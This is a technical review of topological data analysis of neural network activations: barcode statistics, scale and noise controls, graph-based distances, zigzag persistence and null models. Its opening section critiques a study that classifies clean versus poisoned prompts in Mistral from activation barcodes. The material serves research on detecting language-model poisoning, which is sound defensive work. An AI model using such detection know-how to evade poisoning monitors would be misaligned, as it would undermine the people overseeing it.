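Many of the 41 statistics are redundant. After the group removed correlated ones, four to nine remained at each layer of Mistral. At layer 24, the four were the mean H0 death, the number of H1 bars, the minimum H1 persistence and the number of H0 bars. The number of H0 bars should be the same for every subsample of 4,096 points, and it probably remained because a constant has no correlation with anything. The minimum H1 persistence is unlikely to mean much either, since it describes only the shortest-lived loop among thousands of points. The classifier at that layer therefore presumably relied on the mean H0 death, which depends on scale, and the number of H1 bars.

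Fay and colleagues compared the accuracy of barcode summaries with that of standard linear classifiers trained on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activations from Mistral.

| Layer | Linear discriminant analysis | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Barcode summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 16, 24 and 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

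They also trained the linear classifiers on activations that a sparse autoencoder had compressed to 128 numbers, and most of these classifiers did worse. They conclude that barcode summaries generally outperform the linear methods, particularly in early layers.

However, a linear classifier labels one activation at a time, while the barcode classifier labels a set of 4,096 activations, all from the same condition. The second task is far easier, even without topology. Suppose one coordinate is on average 0.1 standard deviations higher for poisoned prompts. A cutoff halfway between the two averages labels 52% of single activations correctly. The mean of 4,096 activations has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so applying the same cutoff to the mean labels 99.9% of sets correctly.

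A fair baseline would give a linear classifier the average activation of each subsample, or just the average length of its activations. The group's checks suggest that the task is easy, since 30 subsamples of 100 points per condition were enough for perfect accuracy in the middle and last layers. The test set was also small, with about 38 summaries per layer, and many of its activations had also appeared in the training summaries. This overlap matters for any significance test, and a later section discusses it.

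In practice, a defender who wants to block one poisoned prompt needs the first kind of classifier. The ICLR version doesn't dispute that linear probes separate the two conditions well, but it argues that probes don't show how the geometry differs, that the two approaches are complementary, and that the classifier matters mainly because it shows which topological statistics differ. The 2025 version went further and called a direct comparison "neither feasible nor meaningful". The paper lists two limits: it doesn't interpret the content of any loop, and it computes only H0 and H1. The earlier version also lists the error introduced by subsampling.

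### The analysis of neurons

The second half of the study does control for scale. It plots each neuron as a point by its values in two layers, with a separate cloud for each prompt. Neurons whose values barely change between the layers lie near the diagonal, and loops form among neurons farther from it. The group computed barcodes for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts in three ways: from the raw values, from values rescaled to mean zero and variance one within each layer, and from rescaled values after shuffling which neuron was which.

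In Mistral, the total H1 persistence computed with raw values from consecutive layers was higher for clean prompts in early layers and higher for poisoned prompts after about layer 12. Fay and colleagues describe this as a phase shift in how the network processes information. The same reversal occurred at about layer 15 in LLaMA-3 8B, but in Phi-3-mini the total stayed higher for clean prompts throughout.

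Rescaling reduced the differences between clean and poisoned prompts and removed the trend across layers, so the trend was probably in scale rather than shape. The 2025 version instead says that the result confirms "genuine shape changes rather than mere magnitude effects". The ICLR version drops this argument and relies on the finding that some difference remains at individual layers after rescaling.

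Shuffling the neurons reduced the remaining difference much further. The group correctly concludes that the difference depends on matching each neuron with itself, but the match may reflect only simple correlation. Suppose the correlation between two layers is 0.95 for clean prompts and 0.90 for poisoned ones, and the points otherwise form plain oval clouds. After rescaling, the poisoned cloud is still 41% wider across the diagonal, and by Steele's formula its H0 bars have a total length about 18% greater. Shuffling brings both correlations to zero and removes the difference, which fits the observed reduction, even though neither cloud had distinctive loops. A stronger control would compare each cloud with random points that have the same correlation. The effect also fades when the two layers are ten apart, as expected under either explanation.

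When prompts have no labels, the variance of total H1 persistence may help identify the layers where clean and poisoned prompts differ most. The layers where total H1 persistence varied most over all prompts were mostly those where the two groups differed most. In Mistral, four of the top five layers were the same on both lists. Part of this agreement is automatic, because a difference between the group means adds to the overall variance. When the groups are equally large, the overall variance is the average variance within the groups plus a quarter of the squared difference between their means.

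### Noisy labels: when length does better than loops

In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (October 2026) report the kind of scale controls that the analysis of whole layers lacks. They trained classifiers on data with some wrong labels and tracked the total H1 persistence of 300 activations from the layer before the output. They ignored bars shorter than 1% of the longest one, so scaling up the cloud doesn't change which bars are counted.

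They first tested how well different statistics track the amount of noise. For each of five combinations of dataset and network, they fitted a straight line that predicts the noise setting from one statistic, measured after ten passes through the training data. The table gives the share of variance the line explained, averaged over the five combinations.

| Statistic | Variance explained |
|---|---|
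| Mean activation norm (length) | 0.936 |
| Total H1 persistence | 0.908 |
| Largest distance in the cloud | 0.790 |
| Total H1 persistence, activations divided by their length | 0.606 |
| Total H1 persistence divided by total H0 persistence | 0.500 |

The average length of an activation, which can be computed in one line of code, did slightly better than the barcode. Without the runs whose labels were completely random, the gap widened to 0.892 for average length against 0.729 for the barcode. Persistence lost a third of its explanatory power when all activations were given the same length. The lines were fitted and judged on the same runs, so none of these figures measures prediction on new data, but they show that much of raw persistence's explanatory power came from scale.

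Sun and colleagues then looked for a difference within a single trained network, where all activations pass through the same weights. Using 4,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, they compared 300 points from those whose labels they had corrupted with 300 from those whose labels they had left alone. They detected no difference after ten passes through the data, but after 50 the group with corrupted labels had more persistence by every measure.

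| Corrupted group relative to clean group | 25% of labels redrawn | 50% of labels redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Total H1 persistence | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| Total H1 persistence divided by total H0 persistence | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Total H1 persistence divided by largest distance | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| Number of loops | 1.24 | 1.36 |

The last three rows don't depend on scale, so enlargement can't explain the result. The direction was the same in all eight training runs for every entry except one, where it held in seven. The geometry had changed before most of the predictions did, since at that stage the network still assigned 71–79% of the corrupted photographs to their original class and only 7–11% to the wrong class it had been taught.

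To find out what kind of change this was, the researchers fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class in each set of photographs, with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and computed barcodes for points drawn from it. The amount by which real persistence exceeded Gaussian persistence didn't differ detectably between corrupted and clean photographs. Differences in the classes' means and covariances may therefore explain the result, without any special loops. The two sets were matched only in size, so their mixtures of classes also differed.

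In another comparison, raw and scale-free measures gave opposite answers. One set of networks was trained on labels changed at random, and another on labels changed between particular pairs of classes. After 10 and 25 training passes, raw persistence was lower in the random condition in all eight runs, while persistence from cosine distances was higher in at least seven of the eight. Activation vectors were about 40% shorter in the random condition, which would explain the reversal. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the type of noise, because an ordering error in the data spoiled the intended design and the random condition changed about 1.8 times as many labels. But it does show that an analyst with only raw barcodes would have reported the wrong sign for the change in shape.

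Removing scale can also reveal a relationship. On CIFAR-10N, a version of the dataset with real mistakes by human annotators, raw persistence had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the error rate. Dividing each activation by its length raised the correlation to 0.94.

### Controls that separate shape from scale

The first step is to measure the size of each cloud and report it beside the barcode. The median distance between points and the root mean square distance from the cloud's mean both measure spread directly, so either is a better divisor for births and deaths than the mean activation norm. The norm is a useful warning sign, but it measures distance from the origin, and a barcode doesn't depend on where the cloud lies. If a cloud moves from 100 to 200 units from the origin, its mean norm roughly doubles and every bar stays the same.

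Dividing every birth and death by the cloud's median distance gives exactly the barcode of the rescaled cloud, so there is no need to recompute it. Suppose that loops in cloud A typically run from 60 to 62 and the median distance is 100, while in cloud B they run from 78 to 80.3 and the median distance is 130. The loops in B last longer in raw units (2.3 against 2) but are shorter relative to the size of the cloud (0.018 against 0.020).

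The choice of divisor affects the result. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, a raw ratio of 1.29 became 1.23 with one divisor and 1.44 with another. The largest distance depends on two points, so a single outlier can change it. Total H0 persistence reflects the spacing of neighbours more than the overall extent of the cloud.

Dividing a whole cloud by one number also leaves differences in length between its activations. If poisoned prompts produce activations of very unequal lengths, the cloud remains stretched outward. Dividing each activation by its own length, or using cosine distance, removes these differences but requires computing a new barcode. It can also discard information if the model uses length to represent part of the input. Sun and colleagues found that such choices can decide the result. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, persistence under noisy training overtook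 persistence under clean training after 30 passes with raw or unit-length activations, but never did when they centred the cloud and divided it by its overall spread. It is best to choose one version as the main analysis before seeing any results and to report the others beside it.

Measurements under several conditions, such as a range of noise levels, allow a quick test for pure enlargement. If all the clouds are copies of one shape at different sizes, total H1 persistence and total H0 persistence grow by the same factor, so plotting the logarithm of the H1 total against that of the H0 total gives a slope of 1. For one image network on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found a slope of 1.58 (95% interval 1.06 to 2.05), so the H1 total tripled as the H0 total doubled. For a small Vision Transformer the slope was 1.03, close to that expected from enlargement alone. The result depends on which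 conditions are included. Across 56 combinations of network and training stage, the slope differed significantly from 1 in 52 when they used four noise levels, but in only 19 when they left out the completely random level.

When an argument relies on a barcode classifier, the analyst should compare it with a baseline that uses only the scale of each point cloud. The baseline is the same logistic regression, trained on the mean norm and median distance of each subsample, with the same training and test split. If the baseline also classifies perfectly, the barcode classifier's accuracy is not evidence about shape. The analyst can then remove the thirty scale-dependent statistics, or divide them by the median distance, and measure how much accuracy remains.

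## Keeping high-dimensional noise from hiding or faking loops

Dividing by the median distance corrects for the size of a point cloud but does not remove its noise. An activation has thousands of coordinates, and small random errors in all of them can add up to more than the width of a loop. The loop's bar may then be too short to distinguish from the bars of loops that arise by chance.

### How small errors add up

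The stability theorem behind the bound for landmark points limits the shift in any birth or death to twice the distance that the points move. But noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates moves a point by about σ√d. Suppose the points lie on a unit circle in 4,096 dimensions and σ is 0.01, only 1% of the radius. Each point then moves by about 0.64, so each end of the loop's bar can shift by up to 1.28. The bar is 1.73 long, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the loop survives.

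The effect on distances is easy to derive. In each coordinate, the difference between two points' errors has variance 2σ². The squares of these differences add up to about 2σ²d, so noise alone puts two points about σ√(2d) apart. Nearly all of this noise is perpendicular to the true difference between the points, so the squares add as in Pythagoras' theorem:

noisy distance ≈ √(true distance² + 2σ²d).

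For a unit circle in 50 dimensions with σ = 0.25, the noise contributes 2.5, which is more than the circle's diameter.

| Pair of points | True distance | Distance with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Close neighbours | near 0 | 2.50 |
| Corners of an inscribed equilateral triangle | 1.73 | 3.04 |
| Opposite points | 2 | 3.20 |

The ideal bar, from near 0 to 1.73, becomes a bar from roughly 2.5 to 3.04, with a death only 1.22 times its birth. Even this is optimistic, because the formula gives the average effect of the noise. Individual distances vary around that average with a standard deviation of about σ, here 0.25, which is almost half the length of the bar. With so many pairs in a cloud of 1,000 points, some points on opposite sides of the hole end up closer together than some true neighbours, and their edges cross the hole early. The same variation creates many loops unrelated to the circle.

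More dimensions make this worse. In 5,000 dimensions the ideal bar would be only 0.06 long, while distances would still vary by about 0.25.

In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) added noise to 1,000 points on a unit circle. In two dimensions, noise left births unchanged but made deaths earlier, because some points landed inside the circle. In 20 dimensions, it made births later. In 50 dimensions, more noise made both births and deaths later, and the true loop could not be distinguished from spurious ones.

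They also compared two copies of the same cloud with different amounts of noise. They proved that as the number of dimensions grows, it becomes almost certain that every loop in the noisier copy forms after every loop in the other has filled. So if loops are born and die later in one condition than in another, this may be only because activations in the first condition vary more in unrelated ways.

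### Outliers need a different remedy

Most noise-resistant distances address the two-dimensional failure, in which a few stray points fill the hole. Distance-to-measure (DTM) assigns each point its root mean square distance to its k nearest neighbours and uses this value to delay the edges of isolated points. In one version, an edge enters at half the sum of its length and the values of its two endpoints. An outlier in the middle of a ring has a high value, so its edges enter late and the hole stays open longer.

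Damrich and colleagues added 50, 100 or 200 outliers to their circle. In two dimensions, 50 outliers harmed the Euclidean barcode, while DTM still scored perfectly with 200. In 50 dimensions, outliers had little effect on the Euclidean barcode because they rarely landed near the middle of the circle.

DTM doesn't help against high-dimensional noise, because such noise isolates every point about equally. If every point has a DTM value of 2.3, the bar from 2.5 to 3.04 becomes a bar from 3.55 to 3.82, so the ratio of death to birth falls from 1.22 to 1.08.

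Fermat distance fails for a related reason. It raises the length of each hop to a power and finds the route between two points with the smallest total, which favours many short hops through dense regions. The noisy circle has no short hops. With squared lengths, a direct hop between opposite points adds up to about 10.25, while two hops add up to at least 12.5. The direct route always has the smallest total, so the method only squares the distances.

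### Principal components

The circle occupies two directions and the noise occupies all 50, so discarding directions removes mostly noise. If the k leading principal components contain the circle, the noise contributes about σ√(2k) instead of σ√(2d).

| Components kept | Noise distance | Ideal bar | Death divided by birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1.80 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.12 to 2.06 | 1.8 |
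| 32 | 2.00 | 2.00 to 2.65 | 1.3 |
| 50 (all) | 2.50 | 2.50 to 3.04 | 1.2 |

(Actual results are somewhat worse, because the procedure favours directions in which the noise happens to be large.)

A drawback of using principal components is that the analyst has to know how many the shape needs. In tests by Damrich and colleagues, keeping too many left noise in the data, and keeping too few destroyed the shape. With the right number, principal components did about as well as the best graph-based distance on the circle, but worse on two linked circles and on the "eyeglasses" shape, a single loop with a narrow neck.

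Projecting activations onto fewer dimensions helps more by reducing noise than by reducing computation, which depends mainly on the number of points. *Topological Steering* keeps 32 components by default, on the grounds that 4,096 dimensions are too many for the computation. Those 32 components may still contain a lot of noise.

In *Curse of dimensionality on persistence diagrams*, Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) analysed the extreme case of few points in many dimensions. They assumed that the true shape occupies a fixed number of coordinates and that independent noise of variance σ² affects all d coordinates. As d grows and the number of points stays fixed, the cloud approaches a regular simplex, in which all distances are equal. Every H0 death then approaches σ√(2d) (they report half this value because they measure ball radius). H1 bars move to larger scales as d grows, but their lengths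 stay bounded and so become negligible relative to their deaths.

In high dimensions, even a little noise in each coordinate can exceed the distances between neighbouring points. In one experiment, 500 points filled a square of side 2, and the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation σ of about 0.003. In 10,000 dimensions, this noise alone puts points about 0.45 apart, roughly ten times the typical spacing between neighbours in the square.

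As a remedy, Hiraoka and colleagues propose normalised principal component analysis, which keeps the first s components and rescales each to the same variance. They prove that births and deaths then stay bounded as d grows. However, their proof also shows that in this limit noise determines the leading components, and the expected squared distance between any two projected points approaches 2s, wherever the points originally lay. They acknowledge that the original geometry is lost. The method keeps the bars from drifting away but doesn't recover the loop, and it still requires knowing s.

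High dimension is less of a problem if the extra coordinates add signal as well as noise. *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2022) studies a model in which every coordinate depends on a hidden variable. As the number of coordinates grows, the principal components of the data concentrate around a shape with the same topology as the hidden variable's. A given layer has a fixed number of coordinates, so the practical question is how large the loop is compared with the other variation.

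### Distances based on nearest neighbours

Noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so a point's true neighbours can still be among its nearest ones. According to *The Curse Revisited* (2021), distances due to noise grow as √d, where d is the number of dimensions, but neighbours become reliable if the differences between true distances grow only slightly faster than the fourth root of d. This slower growth is enough because only the random variation in what noise adds, not the constant shift, can change the order of the distances.

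This suggests building new distances from neighbours alone:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of each point, say 15.
2. Join two points if either is among the other's k nearest, and ignore the lengths of the edges.
3. Use the resulting graph to compute a distance between every two points.
4. Compute the barcode from these distances in the usual way.

The length of the shortest path through the graph is a fragile distance for step 3, although it is the obvious choice and some earlier studies of activations used it. A single wrong edge across the ring creates short paths between points near one end of the edge and points near the other, so the hole fills early.

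Effective resistance depends on all the paths between two points. *SALMAN* (2025), a study of how stable language models are, explains it by treating every edge as a one-ohm resistor. Resistances along a chain add up, while parallel routes reduce the total. The ends of a three-point chain are 2 ohms apart, but opposite corners of a square are only 1 ohm apart because two 2-ohm routes connect them. Suppose the shortest path between two points on opposite sides of a ring has 20 edges, and many parallel routes bring their resistance down to 0.3 ohms. Adding one stray edge between them cuts the path length from 20 to 1 but the resistance only from 0.3 to 0.23 ohms.

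The same quantity has a definition in terms of random walks. Let Hᵢⱼ be the average number of steps that a walker choosing edges at random takes to get from i to j, gᵢ the number of edges at point i, and G the sum of gᵢ over all points. Then

Rᵢⱼ = (Hᵢⱼ + Hⱼᵢ) / G.

In a large, dense graph, nearly all the resistance comes from the edges at the two ends, so Rᵢⱼ approaches 1/gᵢ + 1/gⱼ. If every point has 20 edges, every resistance is close to 0.1, and the distances are again nearly equal. Damrich and colleagues therefore use a correction due to von Luxburg, Radl and Hein:

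corrected Rᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ − 1/gᵢ − 1/gⱼ + 2aᵢⱼ/(gᵢgⱼ),

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins the points and 0 otherwise. Without the correction, the method failed at very low noise levels.

Diffusion distance compares where random walkers end up. If pᵢₘ is the probability that a walker from i is at point m after t steps, then

Dₜ(i, j) = √(G · Σₘ (pᵢₘ − pⱼₘ)² / gₘ).

Random walkers that start close together on a ring soon have similar probabilities of being at each point, while walkers that start on opposite sides don't. Few walkers cross a stray edge, so it has little effect on the diffusion distance. The corrected resistance combines the diffusion distances for all but the shortest walks, so it doesn't require choosing a walk length t.

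### How well these distances worked

Damrich and colleagues compared twelve alternatives with Euclidean distance on a circle, linked circles, eyeglasses, a sphere and a torus, each with 1,000 points. To score a cloud with one true loop, they took the gap between the longest and second-longest bars and divided it by the longest. Bars of 1.0 and 0.2, for example, give a score of 0.8. These are the results for the circle in 50 dimensions:

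| Distance | Result as noise increases |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | score reaches zero at σ ≈ 0.2 |
| DTM | score reaches zero at σ ≈ 0.15 |
| Fermat | no improvement on Euclidean |
| Shortest path | modest improvement |
| Distance in a two-dimensional map (t-SNE or UMAP) | very good |
| Effective resistance, diffusion distance | nearly perfect up to σ = 0.3 |

When σ was 0.25, the Euclidean barcode stopped showing the loop at about 30 dimensions. In another test with half as much noise, the two graph-based distances detected the loop in more than ten times as many dimensions as Euclidean distance did, but eventually failed too. No theorem yet shows how much noise they can tolerate.

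The scoring rule slightly favours effective resistance. The score is zero if every bar has a death less than 1.25 times its birth, and effective resistance behaves like a squared distance, which makes its death-to-birth ratios larger. When the researchers took its square root, the loop fell below the threshold at high noise levels. Diffusion distance isn't squared and still did well, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on this advantage.

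UMAP, which is popular for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, produced false loops by creating holes in the surfaces of the sphere and the torus, even without noise. Counting the bars above the widest gap in the barcode was also misleading. With Fermat distance at σ = 0.3, this rule gave the correct count of one loop in nine of ten trials, but in eight of those nine the loop it selected was clearly noise.

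The group also tested six datasets of gene activity in single cells, where cell division or a parasite's life cycle should produce known loops. Graph-based distances scored highest on all six. In the malaria data, with 5,156 genes and two expected cycles, effective resistance and diffusion distance both scored above 0.9, while the usual correlation distance failed to identify the two cycles.

The other five datasets are weaker evidence about high-dimensional data because earlier processing had already reduced them to 10 or 20 dimensions. For four of them, that processing had also kept only genes with a known link to the cell cycle, whereas someone looking for an unknown loop in activations has no list of relevant features to select.

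### What the graph costs

Effective resistance requires choosing k, and diffusion distance requires both k and t. On three of the synthetic shapes, both methods beat Euclidean distance for nearly all values of k from 4 to 150 and t from 2 to 256. On the torus, however, diffusion walks of eight or more steps smoothed away the loop around the tube, and effective resistance was no better than Euclidean distance until the sample grew to 5,000 points.

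Births and deaths also lose their original units. Because the graph ignores edge lengths, doubling every activation leaves the barcode unchanged, which removes the problem of scale. But a death of 0.09 in effective resistance doesn't give the width of the hole in activation space, and it can change with k or the number of points. Corrected resistance can also be zero between distinct points, as it is for the ends of a three-point chain.

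The most serious risk for activations is that the graph breaks into pieces. Suppose an analyst runs 100 prompts for each day of the week and the activations form seven tight clusters arranged in a circle. With k = 15, all of a point's neighbours belong to its own day, so the graph has seven separate parts and contains no information about their order. The Euclidean barcode would show the loop clearly. Raising k above 99 forces edges between days, but too large a k joins opposite sides of the circle. When clusters are smaller, a large k can also merge separate groups.

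Computing time is a minor cost. For 1,000 points, effective resistance took 0.17 seconds and the H1 barcode took 12.

### Whether activations are noisy in this sense

These experiments added independent noise of equal size to every coordinate. Network activations have no comparable measurement error, because the same prompt gives the same activation apart from rounding. When an analyst looks for the days of the week, the "noise" is mostly information about other things, such as a sentence's topic, grammar and length.

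The distance formula still applies with 2V in place of 2σ²d, where V is the total variance unrelated to the loop. Distances become nearly equal, as in the noisy circle, if this variance is spread over many directions. If most of it lies in a few directions, as may be the case in some language models with large coordinates, distances vary widely and the cloud is stretched.

*Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026), a review that cites Damrich and colleagues, describes high-dimensional but structured data as the favourable case for topology. Activations are structured, but much of that structure may be irrelevant to the question. If activations differ more between topics than between days of the week, each prompt's nearest neighbours will share its topic, and a neighbour graph will show the topics instead of the loop of days. Graph distances reduce random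 variation but can preserve or even emphasise systematic variation.

Changing the prompts is often more effective. The analyst can use the same sentences for every day, changing only the day's name, and average the activations for each day. If the unrelated variance is independent between prompts, averaging 25 prompts divides it by 25, which would reduce a noise distance of 2.5 to 0.5. This method requires a hypothesis about what the loop represents, so it doesn't suit an open-ended search.

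Neuroscientists also process their data before looking for loops. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) binned, smoothed and normalised recordings of head-direction cells, then applied principal component analysis. The resulting loop matched the animal's tracked direction. Separate prompts have no time order to smooth over, so the closest equivalent to smoothing is averaging matched prompts.

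By contrast, *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* uses plain Euclidean distances. These are reasonable for measuring how whole point clouds change during training, but variation unrelated to a loop could hide it.

### Choosing a distance

1. **Measure the unrelated variation.** Hold the variable of interest fixed, vary everything else about the prompts, and compute the total variance V around the mean activation. Repeat this for several values of the variable and average the results.
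2. **Estimate what noise does to the loop.** Compute the barcode of the mean activations, one per value, and replace each birth or death x with √(x² + 2V). If the new death is less than about 1.25 times the new birth, a Euclidean barcode of individual activations is unlikely to show the loop.
3. **Try matched prompts and averaging first.** If the loop then appears with Euclidean distance, there is no need for a graph, and the bar keeps its units.
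4. **For an open-ended search, add effective resistance.** Damrich and colleagues tend to prefer it to diffusion distance because it has one parameter fewer and copes better with outliers. Their benchmark used k = 15 and k = 100, which are sensible starting points for about 1,000 points. Check how many pieces the graph has before computing the barcode.
5. **Use principal components over a range.** A loop that appears with 5, 10 and 20 components is more convincing than one that appears only with 7.
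6. **Keep DTM for stray points in low-dimensional clouds.** It is a poor choice when every point is far from its neighbours.
7. **Fix the settings in advance and inspect the loop.** The benchmark reported the best setting for each distance, which is possible only when the right answer is known. List the prompts along the representative loop.

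## Comparing barcodes and testing the difference

Studies of activations usually compare barcodes, for example from two layers, from a model before and after fine-tuning, or from two kinds of prompt. Barcodes from different samples almost never match exactly, so a comparison needs a measure of the distance between them and an estimate of how large that distance gets when nothing of interest has changed.

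### The distance between two barcodes

The usual distances match the bars of one barcode with the bars of the other. The distance between two matched bars is the difference between their births or the difference between their deaths, whichever is larger. A bar can also stay unmatched, and it then counts for half its length, because each of its ends would have to move that far for the bar to vanish.

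The bottleneck distance is the largest penalty in a matching, using the matching that makes this penalty as small as possible. The Wasserstein distance of order q raises every penalty to the power q, adds them up and takes the qth root, using the matching that minimizes the result. As Gebhart and colleagues note, it approaches the bottleneck distance as q grows.

Suppose one layer has loops from 2 to 8 and from 3 to 4, and the next layer has a single loop from 2.5 to 7.

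| Matching | Costs | Largest cost | Order 2 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 with 2.5–7; 3–4 unmatched | 1, 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 3–4 with 2.5–7; 2–8 unmatched | 3, 3 | 3 | 4.24 |
| all three unmatched | 3, 0.5, 2.25 | 3 | 3.78 |

The matching in the top row is best by both measures, so the bottleneck distance is 1 and the Wasserstein distance of order 2 is 1.12.

Many short bars can raise the Wasserstein distance without changing the bottleneck distance. If the second layer also had 200 loops of length 0.1, leaving each unmatched would add 0.05 to the Wasserstein distance of order 1, raising it from 1.5 to about 11.5. The bottleneck distance would stay at 1. The bottleneck distance is therefore better for a question about one prominent loop. The Wasserstein distance covers the whole barcode, but many tiny differences can dominate it.

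Both distances depend on scale. If the second layer were an exact copy of the first at twice the size, the bottleneck distance between their barcodes would be 6, even though the shape would be the same. The median-distance correction described earlier prevents this.

### What the stability theorem does and does not promise

The bounds given earlier for landmark points and for noise come from a stability theorem, which Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer first proved in 2007. It implies that if no distance between two points changes by more than δ, the bottleneck distance between the old and new Vietoris–Rips barcodes is at most δ. Moving every activation by up to 0.1 changes each distance by up to 0.2, so the bottleneck distance is at most 0.2.

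Very different sets can have identical barcodes. The Y-shaped set and the straight line of 13 points described earlier do, so the bottleneck distance between their barcodes is zero. A small distance between two layers is therefore not evidence that the layers arrange the prompts in the same way.

The theorem also limits the length of new bars but not their number. In the example, any number of loop bars up to 0.4 long could appear, so the number of bars, the persistence entropy and the total persistence can all change a lot. The bound depends on the largest change in any activation, so if one activation moves by 30 and the other 249 stay put, the theorem guarantees only that the bottleneck distance is at most 30.

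Finally, the theorem applies to two given point clouds. It doesn't predict how much barcodes vary between samples of prompts or between training runs, and a significance test requires an estimate of that variation.

### Distances between the layers of an image classifier

Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of activation barcodes in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*. They studied ResNet-18, an image classifier in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers. At each layer, they kept one activation vector for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, the longest among those at different positions in the image. They compared the layers' barcodes by the sliced Wasserstein distance, a variant of the Wasserstein distance that takes less computation. It projects the persistence diagrams onto lines at many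 angles and averages the distances between the projections.

The distances formed a grid-like pattern across the layers. Earlier researchers had found a similar pattern with a different measure and attributed it to the shortcuts. Purvine and colleagues then trained 100 copies of the network from different random starting weights. For a given layer, the distances to the other layers of its own network had an average correlation of 0.91 with the distances to the layers of another copy. They conclude that the measure is robust to the random starting weights.

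The researchers report that the measure fails a test of sensitivity. They deleted principal components from a layer's cloud and checked when its distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between copies of the network. The results depended heavily on depth.

The high correlation may partly reflect the sizes of the clouds rather than their shapes. The paper describes no rescaling of the clouds, and activations were more spread out at some layers than at others. For another tool, the group derived a neighbourhood size from the distance to each point's fifth-nearest neighbour, and this size ranged from 4.2 to 8.7 across six layers. If the architecture largely determines how spread out each layer's activations are, every copy of the network would show the same pattern of distances whatever the shapes of its clouds. Repeating the analysis with rescaled clouds would settle this.

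### Following one loop from layer to layer

Suppose the activations for four prompts A, B, C and D lie at the corners of a square with side 1, in that order. In the next layer they form the same square with B and C swapped. Each layer has one loop, which appears at scale 1 and fills in at 1.41, so every distance between the barcodes is zero. But the first loop runs A–B–C–D and the second runs A–C–B–D. A barcode doesn't record which points form a loop, so comparing barcodes can't show whether the same loop is present in both layers.

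Zigzag persistence, which Carlsson and de Silva introduced, can track a loop because the same prompts occur at every layer. It works as follows:

1. Build one complex per layer, with the prompts as its vertices.
2. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, insert a complex that contains only the edges and triangles present in both.
3. Follow each loop through this sequence. A loop continues into the next layer if an equivalent loop exists in the shared complex and remains unfilled in the next layer.

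The shared complex is contained in the complexes on either side of it, so the inclusions alternate in direction, which explains the name. The output is again a list of bars, but their births and deaths are layers instead of distances. In the example, the two squares have only the edges BC and AD in common, so the shared complex has no loop and zigzag persistence gives two separate bars.

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, applied this to Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia models with 32 layers each. They used 16 sets of 500 last-token activations, mostly from film-review sentences. At each layer they joined every activation to its four nearest neighbours and filled in the triangles and higher simplices. This construction ignores edge lengths, so the growth of activations with depth doesn't affect it.

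One study describes four phases in how loops form and disappear across a model's layers. Many loops form in the early layers and soon disappear. Loops that form in the middle layers last longest. Later layers make fewer, short-lived adjustments. Many new loops then form in the last two or three layers as the model prepares its output. The pattern was similar across models and datasets.

These loops differ from the single long bar of a ring. The group chose four neighbours because that number gave the most holes. With 500 prompts it allows up to about 1,500 loops, most of which are probably gaps in a sparse graph. Their survival then mainly reflects how many prompts keep the same neighbours, so a natural baseline would be the share of edges that two layers have in common. As a control, the group scrambled the order of the tokens in each prompt. Long-lived loops still formed mostly in the middle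 layers, even more so than before, so the middle-layer peak doesn't depend on coherent text. However, loops persisted less in the second half of the model.

As an application, Gardinazzi and colleagues removed the layers where loops changed least and compared the results with those of two existing methods, which chose the same layers as each other. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, removing ten layers from Mistral lowered its score from 62.4% to 53.2% with their method and to 38.2% with the existing ones. The existing methods did better on Llama 2, scoring 44.0% after eight layers were removed, compared with 37.4% for the loop-based method. In both models the two choices of layers differed by a shift of one layer, so the scores are too sensitive to the exact choice to favour either approach.

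In a smaller example, more relevant to an analyst looking for loops, the group gave Mistral twelve prompts asking which month comes four months after a named month. A loop in the activations at the named month's token lasted from layer 5 to layer 14, and one at the final token lasted from layer 21 to layer 32. The group joined each point to its two nearest neighbours. Any graph in which every point has at least two edges contains a closed circuit, which counts as a loop unless triangles fill it. Finding a loop is therefore weak evidence in this design, and whether the loop passes through the months in calendar order matters more.

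### Null models and what each one rules out

A null model provides a baseline for comparison. The analyst chooses one statistic, such as the length of the longest loop or the distance between two barcodes, and computes it for the real data and for many artificial or shuffled datasets, called null datasets. If k of B null datasets give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 999 null datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

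| Null model | What it preserves | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction | number of points and dimensions | the result comes from sample size and dimension alone | unequal variance |
| Gaussian cloud with the real mean and covariance | also the spread in every direction | spread explains the result | clusters, skew and other non-Gaussian features |
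| Shuffled labels | all the activations | a chance division of the prompts | differences in scale, prompt length or topic |
| Shuffled order of layers or checkpoints | every individual barcode | the total amount of change explains the timing | whether the change is one of shape |

The Gaussian cloud with equal variances is often too weak a baseline. In thousands of dimensions, its loops all fill soon after they form. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, which alone can make their bars longer relative to their death values. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the activations is a fairer baseline, and the analyst can generate one even with fewer points than dimensions. Each artificial point is a sum of the centred activations with independent Gaussian weights, divided by √(n − 1), plus the mean. If the real cloud has obvious clusters, the analyst can fit a separate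 Gaussian to each one, as Sun and colleagues did for classes of photographs.

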